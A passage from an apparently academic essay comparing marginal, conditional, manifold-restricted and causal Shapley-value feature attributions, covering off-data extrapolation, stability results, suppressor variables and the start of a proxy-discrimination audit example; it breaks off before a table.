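The first two columns compare each version with no explanation, and the last compares it with the average explanation. A value of 1 means no difference. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Conditional values made people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this as a risk because people may come to trust a model too much. People found the product of marginals clearest, even though it ignores all the relationships among the missing features. Marginal and conditional values scored about the same for clarity.

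The conditional values in this experiment were rough. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a model to predict the Shapley values. In their technical tests, the model's top-ranked feature matched the one from a slower calculation 80% of the time for marginal values but only 63% of the time for conditional values. The slower calculation was also an estimate, which gave more weight to similar cases.

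More importantly, everyone had the same task, which was to decide whether a transaction was fraudulent. That doesn't require knowing how the model would respond to an edited form, or which features carry the same information. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether different purposes need different versions. A direct test would give people at least two tasks, such as predicting how a score changes when someone edits one entry, and guessing a person's score from a single fact about them. Marginal values should help more with the first task and conditional values with the second.

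Tests without users give the argument from purpose only loose support. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial tabular data and found that none was best in all conditions. It recommends that automated modelling tools show users the choice of method and let them make it, instead of fixing it by convention.

### One number and no stated question

The argument from purpose assumes that someone has a question and picks the attribution to fit. In practice, a user often opens a software package and gets a chart with one bar for each feature. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used packages compute marginal values. The package therefore determines which question the chart answers, and the chart doesn't identify that question. A pluralist who tells this user that both versions are valid does not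 tell her how to interpret the bars.

For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers asked experts who don't specialize in feature attribution what explanations European data protection law requires, and showed them SHAP charts among other examples. Some found the charts uninformative, and two thought they might mislead. The experts also criticized the charts' design, so the study doesn't show that clearly stating the question the charts answer would have satisfied them.

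Researchers get confused as well. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two versions in audits of four prediction tasks based on US census data. It reverses the two sides, naming Aas and Frye as supporters of marginal values and Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of conditional ones.

The pluralist's reply is that this is a fault in reporting, and that analysts can fix it by saying what they computed and why. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for this purpose. They argue that a researcher who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the value function has reported an underdetermined quantity. Their ten items ask for:

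1. the model and the exact output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling
3. the baseline or reference population
4. the value function
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
7. the approximation error, random seeds and number of samples
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised
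9. a measure of how faithful or stable the attributions are
10. the known weaknesses that apply

They illustrate it with an invented credit-risk model with 14 features. In the report, they specify marginal filling with 1,000 reference records and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. For tabular data, they recommend using marginal values by default and discussing conditional values when features are structurally linked, for example when one column is calculated from another.

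The checklist is a proposal that no professional body has adopted. It would prevent much of the confusion over names, since readers could tell from the third and fourth items which attribution they were looking at. But it only partly answers the objection. The first three items are grouped under specifying the question, yet none requires the analyst to write down what the user wants to know. The credit-risk example would pass whether the reader was an applicant, an auditor or an economist. An extra item could require the question in one sentence, such as "How does this applicant's score compare with other applicants' scores when we swap in their entries?"

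Sometimes only one option is available, whatever the purpose. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) deals with cases where outsiders have a model's predictions but can't run it on new inputs. They can't compute marginal values directly, because that requires the model's output for mixtures of different people's entries. The paper instead estimates attributions from the data and the predictions alone, and describes them as true to the data by necessity. An outside auditor who wants to know exactly what the model uses might have to settle for these estimates.

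Defenders of the function-only view can accept most of the argument from purpose. They can agree that biologists should look for informative genes and that conditional values sometimes help, but deny that the results explain the model's prediction. Part of the remaining disagreement is about which quantities should be called "attributions". The rest arises because some questions can be read in more than one way. When the refused applicant asks why her score was low, she might mean which entries lowered it, what in her life led to it, or what she could do about it. The bank can know that she wants to understand the decision and still not know which of these questions to answer.

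## What the model does on inputs that never occur

Suppose the bank assumes the refused applicant wants to know which entries lowered her score, so it reports marginal values. To calculate them, it runs the model on mixtures of her entries and other people's. Some of these mixtures describe people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. On the function-only view, an attribution should depend only on the function the model computes, but this leaves open whether the function includes the model's outputs for such inputs.

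### Three models that agree on all the data

In the earlier example of two binary features that are always equal, the only inputs that can occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Consider three models:

$$f = x_1, \qquad g = x_2, \qquad h = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$$

On both possible inputs, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, so the three models give every real person the same prediction. They differ only on the two inputs that never occur.

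| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal values at (1, 1) | Conditional values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $h$ | 0 | 1 | 11 | −10 | 5.5, −5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

To see where the large marginal values for $h$ come from, suppose only $x_1$ is known. Marginal filling then sets $x_2$ to 0 or 1 with equal probability, giving outputs of 11 and 1, which average 6. If only $x_2$ is known, the outputs are −10 and 1, which average −4.5. Adding $x_1$ therefore raises the value by 5.5 whether it is added first (from 0.5 to 6) or second (from −4.5 to 1).

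If we replace the 10 in $h$ with another number $c$, the marginal values become $(1+c)/2$ and $-c/2$. Any two numbers that add up to 1/2 are therefore the marginal values of some model that gives every real person the same prediction as $f$.

None of this violates implementation invariance as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defined it, because they require equal attributions only for models with equal outputs on all inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) calls this the weak form of the requirement. The strong form requires equal attributions for models with equal outputs on the data support, the set of inputs that can occur. Marginal and baseline values satisfy only the weak form, while conditional values satisfy both. Lin and colleagues think the strong form may be a reasonable requirement.

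The strong form conflicts with the dummy axiom. The axiom gives $x_2$ zero credit in $f$, which ignores $x_2$, and $x_1$ zero credit in $g$, which ignores $x_1$. The strong form requires $f$ and $g$ to have the same attributions, so both features must get zero in both models. Anyone who requires the shares to add up to 1/2 must therefore drop either the dummy axiom or the strong form. A defender of the function-only view who keeps the dummy axiom must count outputs on impossible inputs as part of the function.

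Redefining an ignored feature by looking only at inputs that can occur doesn't help either. Among those inputs, $x_2$ never changes while $x_1$ stays fixed, or the reverse, so no such change can affect the output. All three models would then count as ignoring both features, even though the output goes from 0 to 1 when the features change together.

Features calculated from other features cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with two normally distributed inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a third that is their product, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If the first two values are 2 and 3, the third must be 6. When $X_3$ is missing, marginal filling keeps the 2 and the 3 but takes $X_3$ from another example, so the model might receive (2, 3, −0.4). No such input occurs in training, and almost every input used in this step is impossible in the same way.

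If $X_3$ always equals $X_1X_2$ in the data, a model that returns $X_3$ and a model that multiplies $X_1$ by $X_2$ agree on every data point. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are also independent and average zero, marginal values at (1, 1, 1) give the first model's whole prediction of 1 to $X_3$. For the second model, they give 1/2 each to $X_1$ and $X_2$.

The ambiguity is smaller when features are less closely related. If two features have a correlation of 0.85, many people have different values for them, and a model that returns $x_1$ gives those people different predictions from a model that returns $x_2$. The data are then enough to tell which feature the model responds to, at least over the range where the features vary separately.

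### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

Few people would deliberately build a model like $h$, but training fits a model only to inputs that occur, and its outputs elsewhere depend on the learning method and sometimes on chance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied the consequences for permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model's predictions become when someone shuffles one feature's column. This measure scores a feature over a whole dataset, while the Shapley values discussed here explain single predictions, but both require running the model on inputs that combine different people's entries.

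Hooker and Mentch generated outcomes from a known formula with ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. The researchers drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

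With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$ too, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order. In further simulations, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

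The distortion needs both correlated features and a flexible model, since shuffling didn't cause it in the linear models. Hooker and Mentch prove that a linear model's permutation importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and spread, whatever its correlations. A linear model applies the same formula where there are no data, and in this simulation that formula was the true one.

A simpler simulation shows how a forest's predictions can come to depend on a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ had no effect on it, but the two features had a correlation of 0.9. A decision tree predicts the average training outcome in the rectangle where an input falls. Few or no training points lie in the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so the rectangle that covers this corner extends to points elsewhere. In some trees, it extends to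 points where both features are high, and the prediction is high. In others, it extends to points where both are low, and the prediction is low. The forest averages its trees, so lowering $x_2$ in this region lowers the forest's prediction.

Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of the same kind and found that the networks' outputs differed from one another much more in regions far from the data. Shuffling $x_2$ moved inputs into those regions, and the fluctuations there made $x_2$ appear important.

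Hooker and Mentch treat these results as errors because they judge the rankings against the formula that generated the outcomes. A defender of the function-only view can answer that the forest does respond to $x_2$ in the empty corners, so giving $x_2$ some credit describes the forest correctly. That is right, but part of the credit then reflects how trees extrapolate to regions without data and has little to do with the forest's predictions for people like those in the data.

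One remedy is to give each person a new value for the shuffled feature that fits their other features. Another is to train a new model without the feature. Both avoid impossible inputs, and in the simulation with ten features both lowered the ranks of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when they were correlated. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that such scores are proportional to the part of a feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, that is 19% of the variance. For exact copies it is 0%, so both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would score zero for $f$, $g$ and $h$. These remedies measure what a feature adds to the others, which differs from how the model responds to it.

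The choice of method can change how features rank on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance. When they instead trained a new forest after shuffling each feature, temperature seemed quite unimportant. An analyst who used the first method to keep only the top features might have chosen temperature over the year, which ranked higher under the second method.

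*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to SHAP and mentions datasets in which shuffling produces retired children, or people who left high school before they were born. One of its remedies converts the features to a normal scale, as the Gaussian copula estimator does, but shuffles only the part of each feature that the others don't predict. If a Gaussian copula describes the features, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. Like the paper's other remedies, this one measures only the information that a feature doesn't share with the rest.

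### Stability when two models are close on the data

A bank that retrains its model every few months may get new versions that score real applicants almost exactly as before. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, worked out which attributions must then also stay almost the same. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that

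$$\|\phi(f_1) - \phi(f_2)\| \le \|f_1 - f_2\|$$

The right side is the typical difference between the two models' predictions, measured as a root mean square over the population. The left side is the same measure for their attributions, counting all features together. If the predictions typically differ by one point, the conditional values typically differ by at most one point.

Marginal values have no such guarantee. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure the same quantity, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The models $h$ and $f$ differ by $10(x_1 - x_2)$, in which the two measurements nearly cancel. Adding this term to a model typically changes real people's predictions by only 0.14, but it adds $10x_1$ to the marginal value of $x_1$ and subtracts $10x_2$ from that of $x_2$. For a person one standard deviation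 above average, each marginal value changes by about 10 points.

Miroshnikov and colleagues use an expression of this kind to show that the effect on marginal values can grow without bound while the effect on predictions tends to zero. This happens if we replace the 10 with suitably larger numbers as the measurement errors shrink. A model's behaviour on inputs that never occur can therefore make marginal explanations misleading about how it behaves on real cases.

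Miroshnikov and his co-authors also prove that if two models give similar outputs both on real inputs and on the mixtures that marginal filling creates, their marginal values are close. So the instability arises only when models give similar outputs on real inputs but different outputs on the mixtures.

The four researchers, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, still recommend marginal values for explaining the model itself. To reduce the instability, they group strongly related features and treat each group as a single player. In the example of the two equal features, marginal filling then never separates $x_1$ from $x_2$, and the group gets 1/2 from each of $f$, $g$ and $h$. If the groups are independent of one another, their marginal and conditional values are equal, so the marginal values are also stable. But the group's total doesn't show that $f$ uses only $x_1$.

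Lin and colleagues reached similar conclusions for a wider family of methods that remove features. With $d$ features, the Shapley values of two models for the same person satisfy

$$\|\phi(f_1, x) - \phi(f_2, x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\max|f_1 - f_2|$$

The maximum covers only the data support for conditional values, but all inputs for marginal and baseline values. $f$ and $h$ are equal on the data support, so their conditional values must be identical. Their maximum difference over all four inputs is 10, so their marginal values could differ by up to 28, though they actually differ by about 7. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far from the real differences. But in their simulations, logistic regressions with similar outputs on the data differed less in their conditional values than in their marginal or baseline values.

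Conditional values are also less robust to small changes in the inputs. Two applicants with nearly identical entries would normally expect nearly identical explanations. If a model's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its inputs, the same limit applies to $v(S)$ under marginal filling, for every set of known features. Under conditional filling, the limit is higher, because a small change in the known features can also change which values of the missing ones are likely. For a model that returns a probability from two normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, the formula from Lin and colleagues adds nothing to the limit if the features are independent, about 3 if their correlation is 0.9, and about 10 if it is 0.99.

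*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that the marginal values of a tree ensemble are constant within each cell of a grid formed by the trees' split points. Two applicants in the same cell get the same score and the same marginal values, but their conditional values may differ.

### Taking the density of the data into account

Some researchers have looked for a value function that depends on what the model computes but gives little or no weight to unrealistic inputs. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) first require $v(S)$ to be robust, meaning that it changes little when the model changes only slightly where data are common, even if the model changes greatly where data are rare. Formally, if two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon$ for every input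 $x$, where $p(x)$ is the data density at $x$, then their values of $v(S)$ may differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$.

Baseline and conditional values both fail this test, but the test is very demanding. Every value function $v$ discussed so far returns the model's output $f(x)$ once all features are known. If the applicant is very unusual, the test allows $f(x)$ to change a great deal, and $v$ has to change with it. To pass for every possible applicant, a value function therefore can't return the model's output, even when all features are known.

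The solution proposed by Yeh and colleagues, called the joint baseline value function, does this by multiplying each output by the density:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

They prove that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms about both the function and the density. Their dummy axiom, for example, applies only to a feature that affects neither. In the example of the two equal features, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute nothing because they have probability zero. The value is 1/2 when both features are known and 0 otherwise, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/4 each for all three models. An ignored feature can therefore get credit under this value function too.

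The larger problem is that these attributions divide up $f(x)p(x)$, the output multiplied by the density, instead of the output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives an example in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so multiplying it by $f$ cancels $x_1$ and leaves only $x_2$. As a result, $x_1$ gets zero for every person, even though it is the only feature the model uses. The size of the shares also depends on units, since measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies every density by 1,000.

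The same paper proposes ManifoldShap, which starts with marginal filling and then discards any filled-in input outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr], \qquad X_{\bar S} \sim p(x_{\bar S})$$

This is the simplest form of the definition, and the full version allows for causal relations among the features. The definition needs a rule to decide which inputs are realistic, such as a minimum density or a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic ones. Changing the model outside $Z$ then has no effect on the attributions.

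In the bank example, the refused applicant's shares depend on the choice of $Z$. If every combination that occurs counts as realistic, her shares are the marginal ones, −21 for income and −16 for debt. If a combination counts only when at least two in ten applicants have it, two of the four kinds of applicant remain. Those with low income and high debt score 10, and those with high income and low debt score 80. The two kinds are equally common, so the average is 45. Either of her features now determines the other, so knowing one is enough to give her score of 10. The two features therefore split the 35-point difference from the average equally, and each gets −17.5. The bank's records don't determine which threshold is right.

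*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes the choice of region as a trade-off. A larger region brings the attributions closer to marginal values but makes them depend more on the model's behaviour where data are rare. The paper tests the method on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. One model returns $x_1$. A second model also returns $x_1$ within a region that contains 99.9% of the data, but adds $5x_2$ outside it. The paper reports how often each method ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ across 500 data points.

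For the first model, $x_2$ ranked first for none of the points under marginal values, 4% under ManifoldShap, about 20% under a variant of the joint baseline method, and more than 30% under conditional values. For the second model, $x_2$ ranked first for more than half of the points under marginal values and about 10% under ManifoldShap, the lowest figure of any method. Only one real data point in a thousand lies outside the region, but mixing entries from different people produces inputs outside it much more often.

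The paper counts every case of ranking $x_2$ first as a mistake. For the first model, that follows from the dummy axiom. But the second model doesn't ignore $x_2$, so calling its marginal values mistaken assumes that only its behaviour within the region matters. A defender of marginal values would say that they correctly reflect a large difference between the two models.

### When unusual inputs start to occur

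One can defend marginal values on the grounds that what a model does outside the data is still part of its behaviour. If someone enters (1, 0), $f$ returns 1, $g$ returns 0 and $h$ returns 11. Suppose the bank's form asks for income twice, once from the applicant and once from her employer, and the two answers have matched in every past case. Then self-employed people begin to apply, and their forms have a zero in the employer's field. A high earner among them gets a high score from $f$, a low one from $g$ and an absurd one from $h$. The bank could have seen the danger in $h$ from its marginal values of 5.5 and −5 before any of these people applied. It could not have seen it from the conditional values, which were the same for all three models.

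Which inputs can occur depends on who applies, not on the model. Once self-employed people apply, $f$ and $g$ no longer agree on the data support, so their conditional values can differ even though neither program has changed. Anyone who calls two models the same because they agree on the data therefore needs to specify which data and over what period.

This defence justifies looking at unusual inputs, but it doesn't fully justify the mixtures that marginal filling uses. Those mixtures treat the known and missing features as independent, and few real changes in a population would make them so. If self-employed people began to apply, for example, the mismatches would go in only one direction, with a high figure from the applicant and a zero from the employer. A bank that expects such applicants would learn more by running its model on a sample of them, or by using them as the reference population,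 than by averaging over every possible mismatch.

The defence is weakest when no change in the population could produce the inputs. If the bank's software calculates $X_3$ by multiplying $X_1$ and $X_2$, no applicant can have an $X_3$ that differs from the product. A defender of the function-only view can handle this case by treating the multiplication as part of the model. The function then has two inputs, and it is the same function whether the rest of the program reads $X_3$ or multiplies $X_1$ and $X_2$ directly. That option isn't available for income and debt, because their relationship depends on who applies and can change from year to year.

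## Features the model uses that are unrelated to the outcome

Much of the dispute so far has been about credit for features that a model ignores. Researchers also disagree about whether to credit features that a model uses but that are unrelated to the outcome it predicts. The dummy axiom doesn't settle this, because it applies only to ignored features.

### A suppressor variable

Suppose a doctor estimates how severe a patient's disease is from a marker in the blood. The marker rises with severity, but people also differ in how much of it they have when healthy. Let $Z$ be the severity and $H$ the healthy level, both standard normal and independent of each other. The model receives two features, the current reading and the healthy level:

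$$X_1 = Z + H, \qquad X_2 = H$$

The healthy level by itself carries no information about severity. But subtracting it from the reading gives the severity exactly, so the best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. The reading alone can explain only half of the variance in severity. Statisticians call $X_2$ a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

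Suppose a patient has a reading of 0, which is average, and a healthy level of −1. The reading is too high for someone with that healthy level, so the model predicts a severity of 1. The average prediction is 0.

| Filling | Neither known | Only reading known | Only healthy level known | Both known | Reading's share | Healthy level's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
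| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Marginal filling gives all the credit to the patient's healthy level, which is unrelated to the disease, because that level is low while her reading is average. Under conditional filling, neither feature changes the expected prediction by itself. For example, an observer who knows only that her healthy level is low expects a low reading too, and the two cancel. Learning the second feature, whichever it is, raises the expected prediction to 1, so the features share the credit equally.

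### Should credit require a link to the outcome?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) argue that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, meaning that $p(x_j, y)$ differs from $p(x_j)\,p(y)$ for some values. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a model may leave out features that are associated with the outcome. In the example, the condition allows credit for the reading but not for the healthy level.

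Their reason is that when people hear that a feature is important, they assume it is associated with the outcome. If an attribution highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a neurological disease, readers will take the region to be a sign of the disease or even a cause. In one of their examples, a marker's normal level differs between the sexes, and a model uses sex to correct for this. A clinician who saw that sex received credit might conclude that the disease is more common in one sex, although it is equally common in both.

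*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such credit could mislead people. A scientist looking for biomarkers might waste effort on the healthy level. A doctor who knows that the healthy level is unrelated to severity might reject a model that is working perfectly. Someone looking for treatments might try to change the healthy level, which would not affect the disease.

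They also point out that, in an equivalent example, changing the suppressor in the world wouldn't change the prediction. If a drug raised the patient's healthy level by 1, her reading would also rise by 1, and the model would still return 1. They think such cases make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

### Which methods credit suppressors

To test existing methods, Wilming and his co-authors generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The signal distinguishing the classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

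Wilming and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did two versions of permutation importance. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The SHAP version they used accounts for correlations, so the result isn't specific to marginal filling. All of these methods gave substantial credit to the upper right corner, and LRP and permutation importance gave it much more credit than they gave the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

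The best methods came close to a perfect score. One of them, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the blood-marker example, that covariance is 1 for the reading and 0 for the healthy level.

The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the class, so a method based on covariance was bound to do well. The scores measure how far the other methods depart from that criterion, but not whether it is right. Wilming and colleagues also say that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

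Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. They found that marginal and conditional Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all credit the suppressor when the features' noise is correlated. Ranking the features doesn't solve this, because the suppressor's weight in the best model can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested popular methods on image classification problems, including non-linear ones, and found that they often did no better than random scores or simple edge detectors.

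The 2023 analysis also reports that Shapley values that divide up the explained variance give the suppressor no credit. But this depends on reusing the full model's weights for every set of features. If we instead measure how much variance each set can explain, the reading alone explains 1/2, the healthy level alone explains 0, and both together explain 1. The shares are then 3/4 for the reading and 1/4 for the healthy level, so the suppressor gets credit again.

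Judging each feature by itself has a serious drawback, because it can deny credit to features that together determine the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the product $A \times B$ from the earlier example, in which each feature is 1 or −1. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, so neither could get any credit under the association criterion. Wilming and his co-authors acknowledged in 2021 that non-linear problems might need a different definition.

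### The reply that the model does use the feature

A defender of the function-only view can answer that the model uses the healthy level. If a clerk changes that entry from −1 to 0 and leaves the reading alone, the prediction falls from 1 to 0. Giving the healthy level an attribution of zero would hide this dependence. The drug example is consistent with this reply, because the drug changes the patient while the clerk changes only an input.

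Sensitivity(a), one of the axioms behind integrated gradients, supports this reply. The patient differs from a reference patient whose features are both 0 only in the healthy level, and the model predicts 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference, so the axiom requires credit for the healthy level. Anyone who accepts the association criterion must therefore reject Sensitivity(a) for this comparison.

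Hiding the feature could also do practical harm. Suppose a software fault records everyone's healthy level as 0. The model then returns the uncorrected reading, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, twice that of the best model that uses the reading alone. An engineer who believed the healthy level didn't matter might look for the fault elsewhere.

Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, to remove the unused ones, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators alike. But they object that readers draw conclusions about the disease from attributions that describe only the model.

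Someone who rejects conditional values because auditors might misread them can't dismiss the risk that doctors will misread marginal ones. Defenders of marginal values can say that readers who misread them need to be told what the numbers mean, but defenders of conditional values gave the same answer when a feature the model ignored got credit.

Wilming and his co-authors suggest a compromise in which a method reports only features that are both associated with the outcome and important to the model. This compromise fails for this patient if importance means marginal credit. The healthy level is unrelated to the outcome and the reading gets zero marginal credit, so the method has no feature to report that would explain why the prediction is above average.

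### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a method that considers features together but still gives suppressors no credit. The name stands for "causal context". To score a feature $X_j$, the method treats the other known features, $S$, as its context and asks how much $X_j$ reveals about the real outcome $Y$ when someone has set the context in the world:

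$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr]$$

It then averages this difference over the possible contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

In the example, the healthy level gets conditional credit only when the reading is known. Severity and the healthy level both raise the reading, so once the doctor knows the reading is 0, a low healthy level implies high severity. Statisticians call a common effect like the reading a collider. Observing it creates an association between its causes, which they call collider bias.

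If a technician sets the reading to 0 by adding the marker to the blood or removing it, the reading no longer depends on severity or the healthy level. Learning the healthy level then gives no information about severity, so the healthy level's cc-Shapley value is 0. When the reading is the feature being scored, a reading of 0 doesn't change the expected severity by itself, because 0 is the average reading. If the healthy level has been set to −1, however, a reading of 0 raises the expected severity from 0 to 1. The reading's cc-Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 1/2.

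Martin and Haufe illustrate the method with a simulated patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Her glucose level is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate she ate, $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Diabetes has a probability of 15% and is unrelated to breakfast. Working through their formula for a glucose level of 135, the probability of diabetes is 66% if she ate 60 units of carbohydrate but only 3% if she ate 85, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. Ordinary Shapley values for the outcome therefore make a large breakfast look protective. Its cc-Shapley value is zero. Martin and Haufe found that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues also give carbohydrate misleading negative credit.

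In another simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two measures of blood sugar. The ordinary Shapley values associated a high index with lower risk, while the cc-Shapley values correctly associated it with higher risk. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 linear causal models with eight features each. They compared a feature's regression coefficient without context to its coefficient when a second feature was the context. If the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient considerably, but setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. In this test an algorithm inferred the causal graph from the data, which is possible for linear models with suitable noise but not in general.

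Their test on real data used measurements of eight proteins, with one as the outcome. For two of the proteins, ordinary Shapley values often pointed in the opposite direction from the protein's association with the outcome, and cc-Shapley values reduced this discrepancy. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the correct attributions for these data.

The method handles the product of two features better than the association criterion does. When both features are 1, it gives each 1/2, which equals the feature's conditional share. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if the causal graph has no open path between it and the outcome, and the product example has an open path.

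The method has the usual drawback that someone must know the causal graph, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects more than one measured variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, mention a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe elsewhere to remove noise. If the same hidden interference reaches both sensors, setting the probe's value doesn't change the interference in the other signal. With the numbers from the blood-marker example, the method would then give both features an attribution of zero.

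### Explaining the prediction and explaining the outcome

The formula for cc-Shapley values doesn't include the model. Two hospitals with different models of the same disease would get the same values, so neither could use them to check its own model. Marginal and conditional values do explain the model's prediction, but they can credit features that are unrelated to the outcome, because a model can use such features to predict it.

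Replacing the prediction with the outcome doesn't by itself remove the suppressor's credit. The model in the example is perfect, so the prediction always equals the severity, and the conditional shares are 1/2 each whether we explain the prediction or the outcome. The result also depends on what happens to the other features. The last row of the table uses do-Shapley values, which count only a feature's causal effects on the outcome.

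| What the values measure | Method | Reading's share | Healthy level's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the prediction responds to changed entries | Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| How learning a feature changes the expected prediction | Conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What a feature reveals about severity when others are set | cc-Shapley | 1/2 | 0 |
| How changing a feature in the world changes severity | do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

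A scientist looking for biomarkers would want the blood marker to get credit because it is a sign of the disease, but someone looking for a treatment would want it to get none because removing it wouldn't cure the disease.

When a model is imperfect, a feature can be related to its predictions but not to the outcome. Suppose training produces the model $x_1 - x_2/2$, which corrects for only half of the healthy level. Its output is $Z + H/2$, so the covariance between the healthy level and the prediction is 1/2, while the covariance between the healthy level and the severity is still 0. Pattern therefore credits the healthy level if we apply it to the predictions, but not if we apply it to the outcomes. Gjølbye and colleagues, who extended Pattern to non-linear models, fit their explanations to an approximation of the model's output because using the true outcome would explain the task instead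 of the model. By comparing the two results, the doctor can learn that this model overestimates severity in patients whose healthy level is high, even though the healthy level is unrelated to the disease.

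## Proxies, fairness audits and legally required reasons

Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode. Ethnicity then gets a marginal attribution of zero, even in a city where postcode largely reveals it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which decisions on housing loans excluded race but used postcodes, which stood in for race in segregated areas. A critic of the function-only view can object that an audit relying on the zero attribution would have cleared such a lender.

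An invented lender scores applicants only by where they live in a city, giving 80 points to those in the north and 40 to those in the south. Half of the applicants belong to ethnic group A and half to group B. Four in five members of group A live in the north, and four in five members of group B live in the south. The average score is 60, but group A averages 72 and group B averages 48. The table shows explanations of the scores of two applicants from the south, who both score 40.

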